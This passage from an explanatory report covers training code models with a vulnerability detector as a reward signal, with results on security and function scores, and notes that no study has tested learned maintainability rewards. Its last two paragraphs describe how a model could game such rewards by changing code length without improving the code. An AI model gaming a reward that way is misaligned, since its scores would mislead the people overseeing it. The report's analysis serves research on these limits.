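| Empty, so no vulnerability | 1 + 2 − 2 + 2 × (−2) × 1 | −3 |

The last term of the formula widens the gaps between the three programs, which would earn 4, 2 and 1 without it. But a broken program can still resemble the original, and a safe solution with a new design loses points.

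On four sets of labelled code, the detector found 81% of the vulnerabilities on average, and 59% of its warnings were correct. Training with the detector still raised the share of safe programs from 47.6% to 54.0% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the largest of the three models, while the score for function fell from 57.3% to 56.3%. A combined score, which gives credit for function only when the code is safe, rose from 32.5% to 35.8%. Two earlier training methods lowered the combined score to about 20% because they made the model much worse at writing working code.

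The benchmarks used their own vulnerability checks, not the detector that supplied the reward, which makes this a fairer test than using the same monitor to train and grade the model. The gain is modest, however. On the benchmark that ran tests, the combined score rose by only 1.4 points for this model and fell slightly for another. The other benchmark used a judge model to score whether the code worked. All three models are small and old. The method also depends on knowing the type of flaw in advance, and a detector that sees only the code can't check it against a business rule such as who may read an invoice.

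### No comparable test for maintainability

*Beyond Passing Tests* found no well-documented study that trained a model on a learned reward for readability or maintainability and then measured the outcome independently. REAL comes closest to rewarding security, maintainability and function together, but it measures maintainability with a type checker, which looks for values of the wrong kind. It would accept the invoice endpoint with its tax rates written into three branches.

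Independent measurement matters because many of the available scores, including complexity formulas, comment density and judge models' ratings, can change with a program's length. A model could therefore improve on both the reward and the evaluation by changing the length of its code, without making the code easier to maintain. *Beyond Passing Tests* found no study of code that controlled for length.

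Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of a model, one on test results alone and the other on test results plus a maintainability rubric. Other agents, or people, would then make the same changes to code from both, as in the CodeThread experiment. If the rubric worked, changes to the second model's code would succeed more often or take less effort. A higher rubric score would not be enough to show this, because the second model was trained to get one.
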